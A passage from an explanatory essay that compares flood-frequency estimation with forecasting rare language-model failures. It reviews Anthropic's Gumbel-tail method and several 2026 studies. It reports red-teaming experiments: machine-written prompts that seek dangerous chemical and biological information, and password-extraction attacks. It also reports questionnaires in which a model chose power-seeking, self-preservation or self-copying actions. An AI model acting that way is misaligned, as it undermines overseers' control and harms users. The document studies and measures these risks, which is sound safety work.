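Fitting a straight line amounts to fixing the shape parameter at zero. Anthropic supports this choice mainly by analogy with training, where a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used. Searching through more prompts for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimization. The limit theorem for maxima gives some support too, but it also allows heavier tails and bounded tails. Even scores whose maxima approach a Gumbel distribution may not follow a straight line over the range that matters. Normally distributed scores are an example, as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out. The log survival probability of these scores keeps bending downwards, so a straight line would overestimate the highest ones. For Koutsoyiannis's storms, a straight line underestimated the largest values.

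### Three measures of risk

Anthropic used the line to forecast three quantities, including worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment prompts. The line gives the one-in-n level, which the true maximum exceeds about 63% of the time, just as a river has about a 63% chance of exceeding its hundred-year flood within a century.

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. To forecast it, the researcher finds the n at which the line reaches that threshold and takes 1/n as the forecast. This is like estimating how often a river will overtop a levee of a given height.

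Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

In the example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts is about 0.17%, four times the worst-query risk, because the risks of many slightly less dangerous prompts add up. A model can therefore have a high aggregate risk even if no single prompt reliably makes it fail.

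### Tests with harmful requests

The misuse tests covered four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, which had not been trained as assistants. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a model without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out one piece of harmful information.

In most of the tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, word for word, instead of sampling answers. This needs only one pass through the model for each prompt, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words.

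The researchers forecast worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000, an extrapolation ratio of 10 to 900. They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that all the scores follow a normal distribution, so ordinary prompts determine the estimated tail. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), and the log-normal forecasts by 2.4 (a factor of about 250).

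The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true probability 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error in orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The absolute error in the probability averaged less than 0.02, but only because most of the true probabilities were tiny.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tended to overestimate the risk.

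The next table averages the published errors over all nine deployment sizes, in orders of magnitude.

| Evaluation prompts | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

More data helped the Gumbel-tail method a lot and the log-normal fit hardly at all. Shorter extrapolation explains only part of the Gumbel-tail improvement, because the method's error also fell when the extrapolation ratio was held at 100, from 2.15 with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.71 with 500. The method always fits its line to the ten highest scores, which are the top 10% of 100 prompts but the top 2% of 500. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends on more than the extrapolation ratio.

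The results for the largest deployment sets rest on less data than they appear to. When a deployment set has 50,000 prompts or more, 100,000 prompts are enough for only one evaluation set and one deployment set per topic and model. That gives at most 76 forecasts for each evaluation size, and the forecasts for 60,000 and 90,000 prompts share most of their data. This may be why the error drops at 90,000 prompts for every evaluation size, although it should rise as the forecasts extrapolate further.

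To forecast behaviour frequency, the researchers used the probability of a key word within the harmful sentence, and forecast only cases too rare to be expected in the evaluation set. They repeated each forecast with 1,000 randomly chosen evaluation sets. The average error was 0.80 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method and 3.66 for the log-normal fit. When they averaged the forecasts from all the evaluation sets, the Gumbel-tail error fell to 0.38, so much of it came from which prompts happened to be sampled. The log-normal error fell only to 3.45, because the fit was converging on the wrong answer, as a Gumbel curve does when fitted to a river with heavy-tailed floods.

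Forecasts of aggregate risk gave similar results, with average errors of 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude from 1,000 evaluation prompts. These forecasts covered deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, but the researchers made the larger deployment sets by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts. Tests above 100,000 therefore added little, because they could not include any prompt rarer than one in 100,000.

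A smaller experiment used real answers instead of the fixed sentence. It sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each of 10,000 prompts per topic and counted the answers that contained the key word. Forecasts of worst-query risk for 1,000 to 10,000 prompts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When the riskiest evaluation prompt produced the key word less than half the time but a deployment prompt produced it more than half the time, the method predicted the change in 75% of cases.

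This is the most realistic of the misuse tests, and the result is encouraging. But it is also easier, because a few hundred samples can't measure very small probabilities and the extrapolation ratio never exceeded 100. Also, an answer that contains the key word may not be useful to an attacker.

Anthropic also tested using the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. The better model costs more per prompt, so it writes fewer. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

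### Tests with misaligned choices

The same method can forecast failures that nobody is trying to cause. Companies that build on a language model give it a system prompt, which sets its role and manner, and some prompts might accidentally make the model behave badly. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 107 questions, each with two possible actions. In one of the actions, the model would seek power, preserve itself, or try to copy itself or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose that action.

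Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.06 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The forecast error was far smaller than in the misuse result, but many of the questions were easy because some system prompt in the evaluation set already made the model choose badly. On questions where no system prompt did so more than half the time, the error was 0.19 for the forecasts and 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

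The Gumbel-tail method had a larger advantage in forecasting how many system prompts would make the model prefer the bad action, with an average error of 1.05 orders of magnitude against 4.10 for the log-normal fit. It had no clear advantage when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure of a system prompt's tendency, and the two methods then had similar errors in forecasting worst-query risk.

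Anthropic cautions that the questions were artificial and that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when acting freely. For forecasting real misconduct, this possible mismatch is a bigger problem than any of the measured errors. Accurate forecasts of questionnaire answers are still evidence that the tail of elicitation probabilities can be regular, and these prompts came from a process that wasn't searching for failures.

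### Why forecasts tend to be too high

Schwarzer and Niekum traced the sources of the method's errors mathematically by splitting the error in the highest forecast score into a rank term, a curvature term and an occupancy term, plus a remainder that is small when the tail is smooth.

The rank term is present even if the tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the ranks of the ten highest scores as exact positions on the line. Those scores actually scatter widely and tend to lie further out than their ranks imply, so the fitted line usually climbs too fast. On a straight tail, the forecast overshoots the true maximum by an average of about a third of the true rise in score between evaluation and deployment, whether the extrapolation ratio is 10, 100 or 1,000. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the size of this bias by running the method on a million simulated evaluation sets at each ratio.

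In the invented example, that bias would make the forecast for 100,000 prompts about three to four times too high. It also fits Anthropic's findings that only a third of the misuse forecasts were too low and that overestimates in the budget experiment grew with the length of the forecast. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but the bias holds only on average, so an individual forecast can still be far too low.

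The curvature term works like the shape parameter of a flood curve. If the scores thin out faster than a straight line implies, the forecast is too high, which adds to the rank bias. If they thin out more slowly, the forecast is lower and may fall below the true value.

The occupancy term covers mixed populations. Suppose that a fraction ε of prompts belongs to a rare and much more dangerous kind. The probability that none appears among M evaluation prompts but at least one appears among N deployment prompts is

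(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If one prompt in 10,000 is of a rare kind, there is about a 90% chance that an evaluation set of 1,000 contains none of them while a deployment set of 100,000 contains at least one. The ten highest evaluation scores then all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low even if the line fits those scores well. The same arithmetic applied to summer floods on the Ahr.

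If the evaluation set contains one or two of the dangerous prompts, the forecast becomes erratic, because each extra one changes the slope. The method works again once the set contains enough of them to fill the ten highest scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated the problem with a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately good attempts to extract it, and a few were computer-optimized attacks. In one illustrative case, the forecast probability that the worst deployment prompt would make the model leak the password was 35%, but the true probability was 93%.

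To fix this, they trained the model until its tail became straight enough to forecast. With new passwords, this cut the squared error in the log probability about 60-fold, and it also made the worst leaks much less likely. The error fell only about 1.4-fold in three runs with a larger model, partly because that model's forecasts were more accurate to begin with. The training examples included the optimized attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that this training would help with a kind of attack the developers had never seen.

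The occupancy term had little chance to appear in Anthropic's tests. Each set of 100,000 harmful requests came from one model following one set of instructions, so the requests were less varied than those of real users. The evaluation and deployment prompts were also drawn at random from the same set.

Schwarzer and Niekum also scored hundreds of thousands of real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and forecast from 5,000 conversations to 50,000. If the tail were straight, the forecasts would overshoot by about 34% of the expected rise. The actual overshoot was about 107% for a toxicity rating, 80% for the length of the answer, 36% for the average improbability the model assigned to each word, and 15% for the probability of an offensive first word. The method underpredicted only the improbability of a whole answer, by 29%.

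The sizes of the errors changed when the researchers drew the samples differently, but the first four errors remained positive. Schwarzer and Niekum think the large overshoots occur when scores approach an upper limit just beyond the evaluation data and the line continues past that limit. Larger evaluation sets did not remove the overshoot for most of the measures.

These measures come from a very small model and are mostly not failures, so they don't show what the tail of dangerous behaviour looks like in a leading system. They do show that forecast errors can differ in both size and direction between tails from the same set of conversations. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction for one behaviour will suit another.

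### Rare outputs of a known prompt

The Gumbel-tail method requires an elicitation probability for each evaluation prompt, and estimating a small probability by ordinary sampling takes many samples. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing none. Anthropic suggested importance sampling as a way to use fewer samples, and other researchers developed it and related methods in 2026.

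These methods address two problems that are easy to confuse. A model may fail once in a million queries because every prompt carries a one-in-a-million risk, or because one prompt in a million makes it fail every time. Sampling a single prompt many times would reveal the risk in the first case, but would reveal nothing in the second unless the tester happened to choose a prompt that triggers the failure.

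In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare outputs from known prompts. They first sampled five openly available models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

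To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and add the difference to its activity while it writes. They then sample from the unsafe copy and correct for the change. If the original model would produce an answer x with probability p(x), and the copy produces it with probability q(x), each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate is the average over all k samples:

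(1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the copy answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those harmful answers. A thousand samples from the copy then include about 500 harmful answers, each counted as 0.0002. These add up to 0.1, and dividing by the thousand samples gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

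The unsafe copy must not differ too much from the original model, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the average. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or use the unsafe copy only for the opening words. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

That comparison can confirm probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check them. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings and an automatic judge of harm. If the unsafe copy rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show the error.

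The most important finding for forecasting is that slightly rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. In one case the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such changes somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewrites did produce harmful answers sooner. An accurate elicitation probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from people who ask for the same thing in their own words.

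Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewrites to predict how likely the other 70%, the deployment set, was to include at least one above a given risk, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test, because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the set used to make the predictions. The split was also random, so almost every request in the deployment set had rewrites in the other set too.

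*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that doesn't require building an unsafe copy of the model. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, using the model's internal activity early on and a harm score later. It then copies answers in groups with few and drops some in groups with many, while keeping each group's total weight the same. One unfinished answer with 1% of the weight might become ten copies with 0.1% each. This resembles the ensemble boosting of severe storms in weather simulations.

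Grouping the answers badly makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because every word still comes from the original model. In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of producing a toxic story. The best versions of the method came within 5% of that figure on average, while the method from Angell and colleagues gave an estimate that was 35% too high.

Chance could easily explain that difference. The reference figure came from about a million ordinary samples, which would have included only about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is around 28%. Estimates from single runs of either method also varied by more than the probability they were estimating. By Liu and colleagues' measure, their best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling on this task, and a version guided by the harm score alone was less than half as efficient.

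The new method has a clearer advantage when developers change their definition of harm, which they do quite often. Liu and colleagues ran both methods for one level of toxicity, then lowered the threshold so that more stories counted as toxic. The true probability rose about sevenfold. Using the old samples, weighted ensembles estimated the new probability to within 15%, but importance sampling underestimated it by 58% because the unsafe copy had concentrated on stories that met the original definition.

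### Rare prompts

To estimate how often a rare prompt will turn up, a researcher first has to define which prompts are possible and how likely each one is. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts by converting random numbers into strings of 40 word fragments from a small model's vocabulary. The failure they study most is an answer of 20,000 word fragments or more, which wastes computing power.

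Their method calculates a small probability by multiplying several larger ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% that produced the longest answers, all above 878 fragments. They varied these prompts slightly to make a new set whose answers also exceeded 878 fragments, and again kept the top 10%, now above 1,719. A third round raised the threshold to 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of the prompts produced answers that reached 20,000 fragments, so the estimated probability of such an answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The method used 3,700 prompts in total. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

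For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1 in 76. Both are commercial models from earlier in 2026, and the method needs only their answers, not access to their internal workings. In four test cases with open models, most estimates agreed with ordinary sampling, but Eshra and colleagues did not check probabilities as small as the one for Claude.

Eshra and colleagues make clear that none of these figures is a failure rate for real use. Few users would type random strings, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. The probability of a rare prompt also depends on the assumed population of prompts as much as on the model. Changing the small model that supplied the vocabulary altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, although the model under test stayed the same.

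Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied much rarer prompts in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using models small enough for the true probabilities to be measured reliably. The rare prompts were those that made one particular word the model's top choice for the next word. Earlier researchers had measured the probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts through each model, and Parulekar and Liu used words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A word at the lower end would be the top choice for only about four of the 4.3 billion prompts.

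The methods that searched for suitable prompts often found none for the rarest words, so they gave an estimate of zero. Another method recombined pieces of the model's internal activity as if they were independent. It never gave zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest words. Parulekar and Liu's own method multiplies probabilities across successive levels, as Eshra's does, but varies the internal activity instead of the prompt. Its estimates were less biased overall but more scattered, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of internal activity had the wrong tail.

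The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method performed best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the method that consistently overestimated did better. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably choose the method that overestimates, but one using the estimates to divide testing effort among many possible failures would have more reason to choose Parulekar and Liu's.

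## What flood experience implies for billion-query forecasts

None of these experiments checked a forecast for a billion queries. Anthropic compared its worst-query forecasts with real results for at most 90,000 prompts, because a full-scale check would require generating millions or billions. It still expects the method to work for billions of queries, which it writes would need "only [...] slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". Hydrologists have extended similar lines for about a century, and their results suggest that this expectation is too optimistic. This is an inference from one field to another, and rivers and language models may have quite different tails.

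### How far away a billion queries is

Some dam engineers extrapolate even further. *Technical Basis for Extending Flood Frequency Curves Beyond Current Consensus Limits* (Neff and Wright, 2022) reports that safety studies for US government dams in the West need estimates of floods with annual chances from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100 million. Gauge records there rarely exceed 100 years.

| Forecast | Evidence | Target | Extrapolation ratio | Powers of ten |
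|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred-year flood | 50 years | 100 years | 2 | 0.3 |
| 10,000-year dam standard | 50 years | 10,000 years | 200 | 2.3 |
| Rarest flood in a US dam study | 100 years | 100 million years | 1 million | 6.0 |
| Published language-model test | 900 prompts | 90,000 prompts | 100 | 2.0 |
| Billion-query forecast | 3,000 prompts | 1 billion queries | about 330,000 | 5.5 |

Dam engineers do not extend one gauge's curve to estimate the 100-million-year flood. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019) lists how far analysts can credibly extrapolate from each kind of evidence. The limit for a single gauge is usually the 100-year flood, or the 200-year flood at best. Records from a whole region extend the limit to between 500 and 1,000 years, and sediment evidence from the site extends it to between 4,000 and 10,000. Combining every kind of regional evidence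 extends it to 100,000 years under the best conditions.

The single-gauge limit is about twice the length of the record, and the limit with sediments is about as long as the present climate has lasted. Neff and Wright say that extensions beyond the data cannot be verified, and that engineers must rely on professional judgement for floods rarer than the 10,000-year flood. They also describe capping the curve at the largest flood thought physically possible. A language model has no comparable ceiling other than a failure probability of 100%.

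The single-gauge rule would support a forecast for about 6,000 queries from 3,000 test prompts. The rule shows how cautious people become when they have to act on such estimates. But it comes from experience with rivers, not from a theorem, so it doesn't show that a billion-query forecast must fail.

Anthropic's claim is about distance on a logarithmic scale. Going from 900 prompts to 90,000 covers two powers of ten, while going from 3,000 to a billion covers five and a half, nearly three times as far. The ten scores that determine the line span only one power of ten, from the one-in-300 level to the one-in-3,000 level.

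In Beard's test, Gumbel estimates were much less accurate for floods ten times rarer. Floods exceeded the estimated hundred-year level about three times as often as predicted, and the thousand-year level about eleven times as often as predicted. USGS's *Flood-frequency estimation for very low annual exceedance probabilities* (2020) similarly warns of large uncertainties when analysts extend a single gauge's curve beyond the thousand-year flood.

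Anthropic's published misuse forecasts were fairly accurate over the range they covered. Of those that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Extrapolating to a billion takes no extra work, but neither this result nor the flood record gives a reason to expect similar accuracy there.

### A worked example

Suppose that an evaluation of 3,000 prompts puts the one-in-3,000 score at −2, which is an elicitation probability of about 0.06%. The fitted line has a scale of 0.15, so the score rises by 0.15 each time the number of queries grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The general formula, with the same shape parameter ξ as for floods, is

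ψ_n = −2 + (0.15/ξ)[(n/3,000)^ξ − 1]

When the shape is zero, this becomes the straight line −2 + 0.15 ln(n/3,000). For a billion queries, the logarithm is 12.7, so the score is −0.09 and the elicitation probability is 33%. The table gives the forecast probability for the riskiest prompt using a straight line and two slightly bent ones.

| Queries | Shape −0.1 | Straight line | Shape 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
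| 30,000 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 300,000 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| 3 million | 3.0% | 7.3% | 19% |
| 1 billion | 8% | 33% | 85% |

At 300,000 queries, the extrapolation ratio is 100, as in the published test, and both bent curves are within a factor of two of the straight line. Anthropic's misuse forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so its tests could hardly have detected a bend of this size. At a billion queries, the same bend determines whether the riskiest prompt usually fails or usually works.

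The curves differ even more in how often they predict a prompt will make the model fail more than half the time. The straight line implies about one such prompt in 21 billion. A shape of 0.1 implies one in 39 million, or about 26 in a billion queries. A shape of −0.1 implies none, because it caps the elicitation probability at 19%.

Ten scores give almost no information about the shape. By the standard large-sample formula, the standard error of a shape estimated from the ten highest values is about 0.32, three times the difference between neighbouring columns. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 values from the tail.

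The slope is uncertain too, even if the tail is perfectly straight. The most efficient estimate from ten scores has a standard error of about 32%, and moving one standard error either way puts the forecast for the riskiest prompt in a billion between 13% and 55%. The Gumbel-tail method uses a less efficient fit, with a standard error of about 45%, which widens the range to between 8% and 63%.

The fitted line also tends to rise too fast. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a later version of their paper, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) calculate that a line fitted to ten scores rises 1.32 times as fast as the true line on average. In this example, the average forecast score would be about 0.7 too high, which would turn a true 33% into a forecast of about 58%. They derive corrections that remove this bias, but the forecast would still vary a lot from one evaluation set to another.

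Forecasts of the total number of failures are much less sensitive to the shape. A billion prompts would include about 333,000 at or above the one-in-3,000 level. If the model answers each of these once, the straight line implies about 900 failures, and the bent curves imply about 700 and 1,300. With the 45% error in slope, the range is about 450 to 1,800. The total varies less because about three-quarters of these failures come from prompts that fail less than 2% of the time, which are not far beyond the evaluation data. Forecasting how many harmful answers to expect is therefore easier than forecasting whether any prompt reliably produces one.

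### Failures that no curve can rule out

All of these estimates assume that the dangerous prompts belong to the same tail as the ones tested. Without that assumption, 3,000 independent trials with no failures show only that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about a million failures.

Measuring elicitation probabilities does not lower this bound. Even if all 3,000 prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, up to 1 in 1,000 of the prompts in deployment could belong to an unseen kind that fails every time. The difference between the 900 failures forecast by the line and the million allowed by the bound comes entirely from the assumption about the tail. A developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to show by testing alone that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

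Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a dangerous kind. An evaluation of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of containing none, while a billion queries would include about 10,000. If half of those led to failures, there would be 5,000 failures, several times the number that the line predicts. The Ahr's gauge record had the same weakness if, as hydrologists suspect, the river's largest summer floods had a different cause from its other floods. The evaluation would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the dangerous kind. To have the same chance of including ten, enough to fill the ten highest scores, it would need about 1.6 million.

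Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can be far too low on real prompts, even when extrapolating over a short range. They used WildChat prompts labeled toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60, although the extrapolation ratio was only 8. Developers therefore can't rely on the method's usual tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

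### What flood practices would require

Pooling could make the slope more precise. If ten models had tails with the same scale, using their hundred highest scores would cut the standard error of the slope from 45% to 14% and narrow the range in the example to between 24% and 43%. The standard error of the shape would still be about 0.1, which is enough to widen the range back to 8% to 85%. The developer would also need a similarity test like the one for rivers, to check whether the models' tails differ by more than chance. Grouping models by company may not work, because safety training can change the tail. Basin properties were similarly a poor guide to the shape of flood curves.

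Related prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts, like gauges that record the same storm. Angell and colleagues tested 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests. If the scores of rewrites of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, each set of 25 would provide about as much information as two independent prompts, and the whole collection about as much as 600.

The Bureau of Reclamation also recommends separate curves for floods with different causes. For a language model, the corresponding groups might be ordinary questions, deliberate attacks and long automated tasks. The developer would need enough prompts of each kind and a good estimate of how often each kind occurs. Separate curves don't help with a kind that nobody has thought of.

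Records from earlier deployments could extend a short test record, as historical floods extend a river's gauge record. Suppose a model has answered 100 million queries without a failure, under monitoring that would have caught any. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 33 million, which allows about 30 failures in the next billion similar queries instead of a million.

The perception threshold matters as much for AI failures as for floods. On the Rhône, doubt about the threshold removed almost all the benefit of using the old floods. If a company's monitoring catches only one failure in ten, the bound rises from 30 to 300. A company that wants to forecast from its own incidents would therefore have to measure its detection rate, for example by planting known failures among the queries it monitors. Public reports of incidents are a weaker source, because people mostly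 report failures that did visible harm, and an analyst also needs to know how many queries produced them.

Researchers have borrowed split-sample checks, but they mostly split the prompts at random, which makes the test as lenient as Beard's split by alternate years. A harder test would use one month's prompts to forecast failures in the next month's, or use some kinds of attack to forecast failures under others. Schwarzer and Niekum did something like this in their password experiment. They took the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families, and the typical error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude.

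Splitting a dataset to test a forecast cannot check it at a scale larger than the whole dataset. Applying the caution that Kochanek and colleagues showed about very rare floods would therefore mean limiting claims based on Anthropic's tests to forecasts for up to about 100,000 prompts.

Hydrologists usually publish an interval with a flood estimate, and the Bureau of Reclamation tells analysts to quantify uncertainty. An interval for a billion queries should cover uncertainty in the shape of the tail as well as its slope, since assuming a straight line would leave out the larger error. The average over plausible shapes also matters. If the three shapes in the example are equally likely, the expected number of prompts that fail more than half the time is about 9 in a billion queries, compared with 0.05 for the straight line alone. Nearly all of that average comes from the heaviest tail, as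 it did for dam spillways.

### Where a model differs from a river

A developer can generate another million prompts, while a hydrologist must wait a year for each new annual peak. With a million test prompts, a billion queries is 1,000 times the size of the test set instead of 330,000 times. If the tail is straight up to the one-in-a-million level, a bend of 0.1 in either direction beyond it gives a range of 23% to 50% for the riskiest prompt, instead of 8% to 85%. If none of the million trials fails, the upper bound falls to 3,000 failures in a billion queries. Hydrologists can add data in a comparable way only by simulating weather, which introduces the simulator's own errors, whereas a developer can test the real model and has to simulate only its users.

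Developers can also aim their tests at a suspected weakness, which hydrologists can't do with floods. If a developer suspects that a kind of prompt making up 1 in 100,000 queries is dangerous, it can write 3,000 prompts of that kind. A billion queries would contain about 10,000 such prompts, so the extrapolation ratio within that group is only about 3. Targeted testing is probably the most useful advantage over flood estimation, but it depends on suspecting the right kind of prompt.

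Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a known prompt from 500 samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes generating rare outputs deliberately, because events that never appear in development are likely to become prominent in deployment. But Anthropic notes that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

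Elicitation probabilities also measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, so the developer learns something from every prompt without waiting for a failure. Hydrologists get similar information from moderate floods. In both cases, the near misses may have different causes from the most extreme events.

Unlike a hydrologist, a developer can also change the tail being forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to have a more predictable tail. This barely helped their larger model at first, but with a stronger system prompt and new attacks, it cut the squared error at least 131-fold at all four model sizes they tried, up to 8 billion parameters. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler form of training cut it only about threefold.

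Models are also harder to forecast than rivers because attackers deliberately search for prompts that work and share them. If someone finds the prompt from the example that produces a harmful answer 33% of the time and tries it ten times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 98%. Thousands of people might then copy it, and a random sample of prompts would no longer predict the number of failures. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for models.

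Even a small change in users' behaviour could matter at this scale. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest prompts. Parulekar and Liu warn that such shifts, whether deliberate or accidental, can make catastrophic failures much more common. Climate change poses a similar problem for hydrologists, but usually over decades.

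AI failures are also harder to define in advance than floods. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which compares the analysis of AI risk with climate science and insurance, argues that AI risks differ from others most critically in how far people can anticipate their content. A flood analyst knows that the dangerous event will be a high flow at a particular place. The Gumbel-tail method can forecast only a behaviour that someone has already defined and can score.

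Hydrologists will probably not live to check an estimate of the thousand-year flood, but a widely used model can receive a billion queries in a day. Anthropic suggests updating the forecast during deployment, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far. A developer could also release the model in stages, for example to 300,000 queries, then 30 million, then a billion. Each forecast would then extrapolate by a factor of about 100 or less, which is within the range of the published tests.

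Unlike a forecast made before release, staged release would let the first failure of a new kind affect real people, so it suits harms that a company can detect quickly and reverse. Companies also replace their models within months, and a new model may have a different tail. Evidence from a billion queries to the old model is then useful only if the two models are similar enough, just as a long record from a neighbouring river is useful only if the two rivers are.
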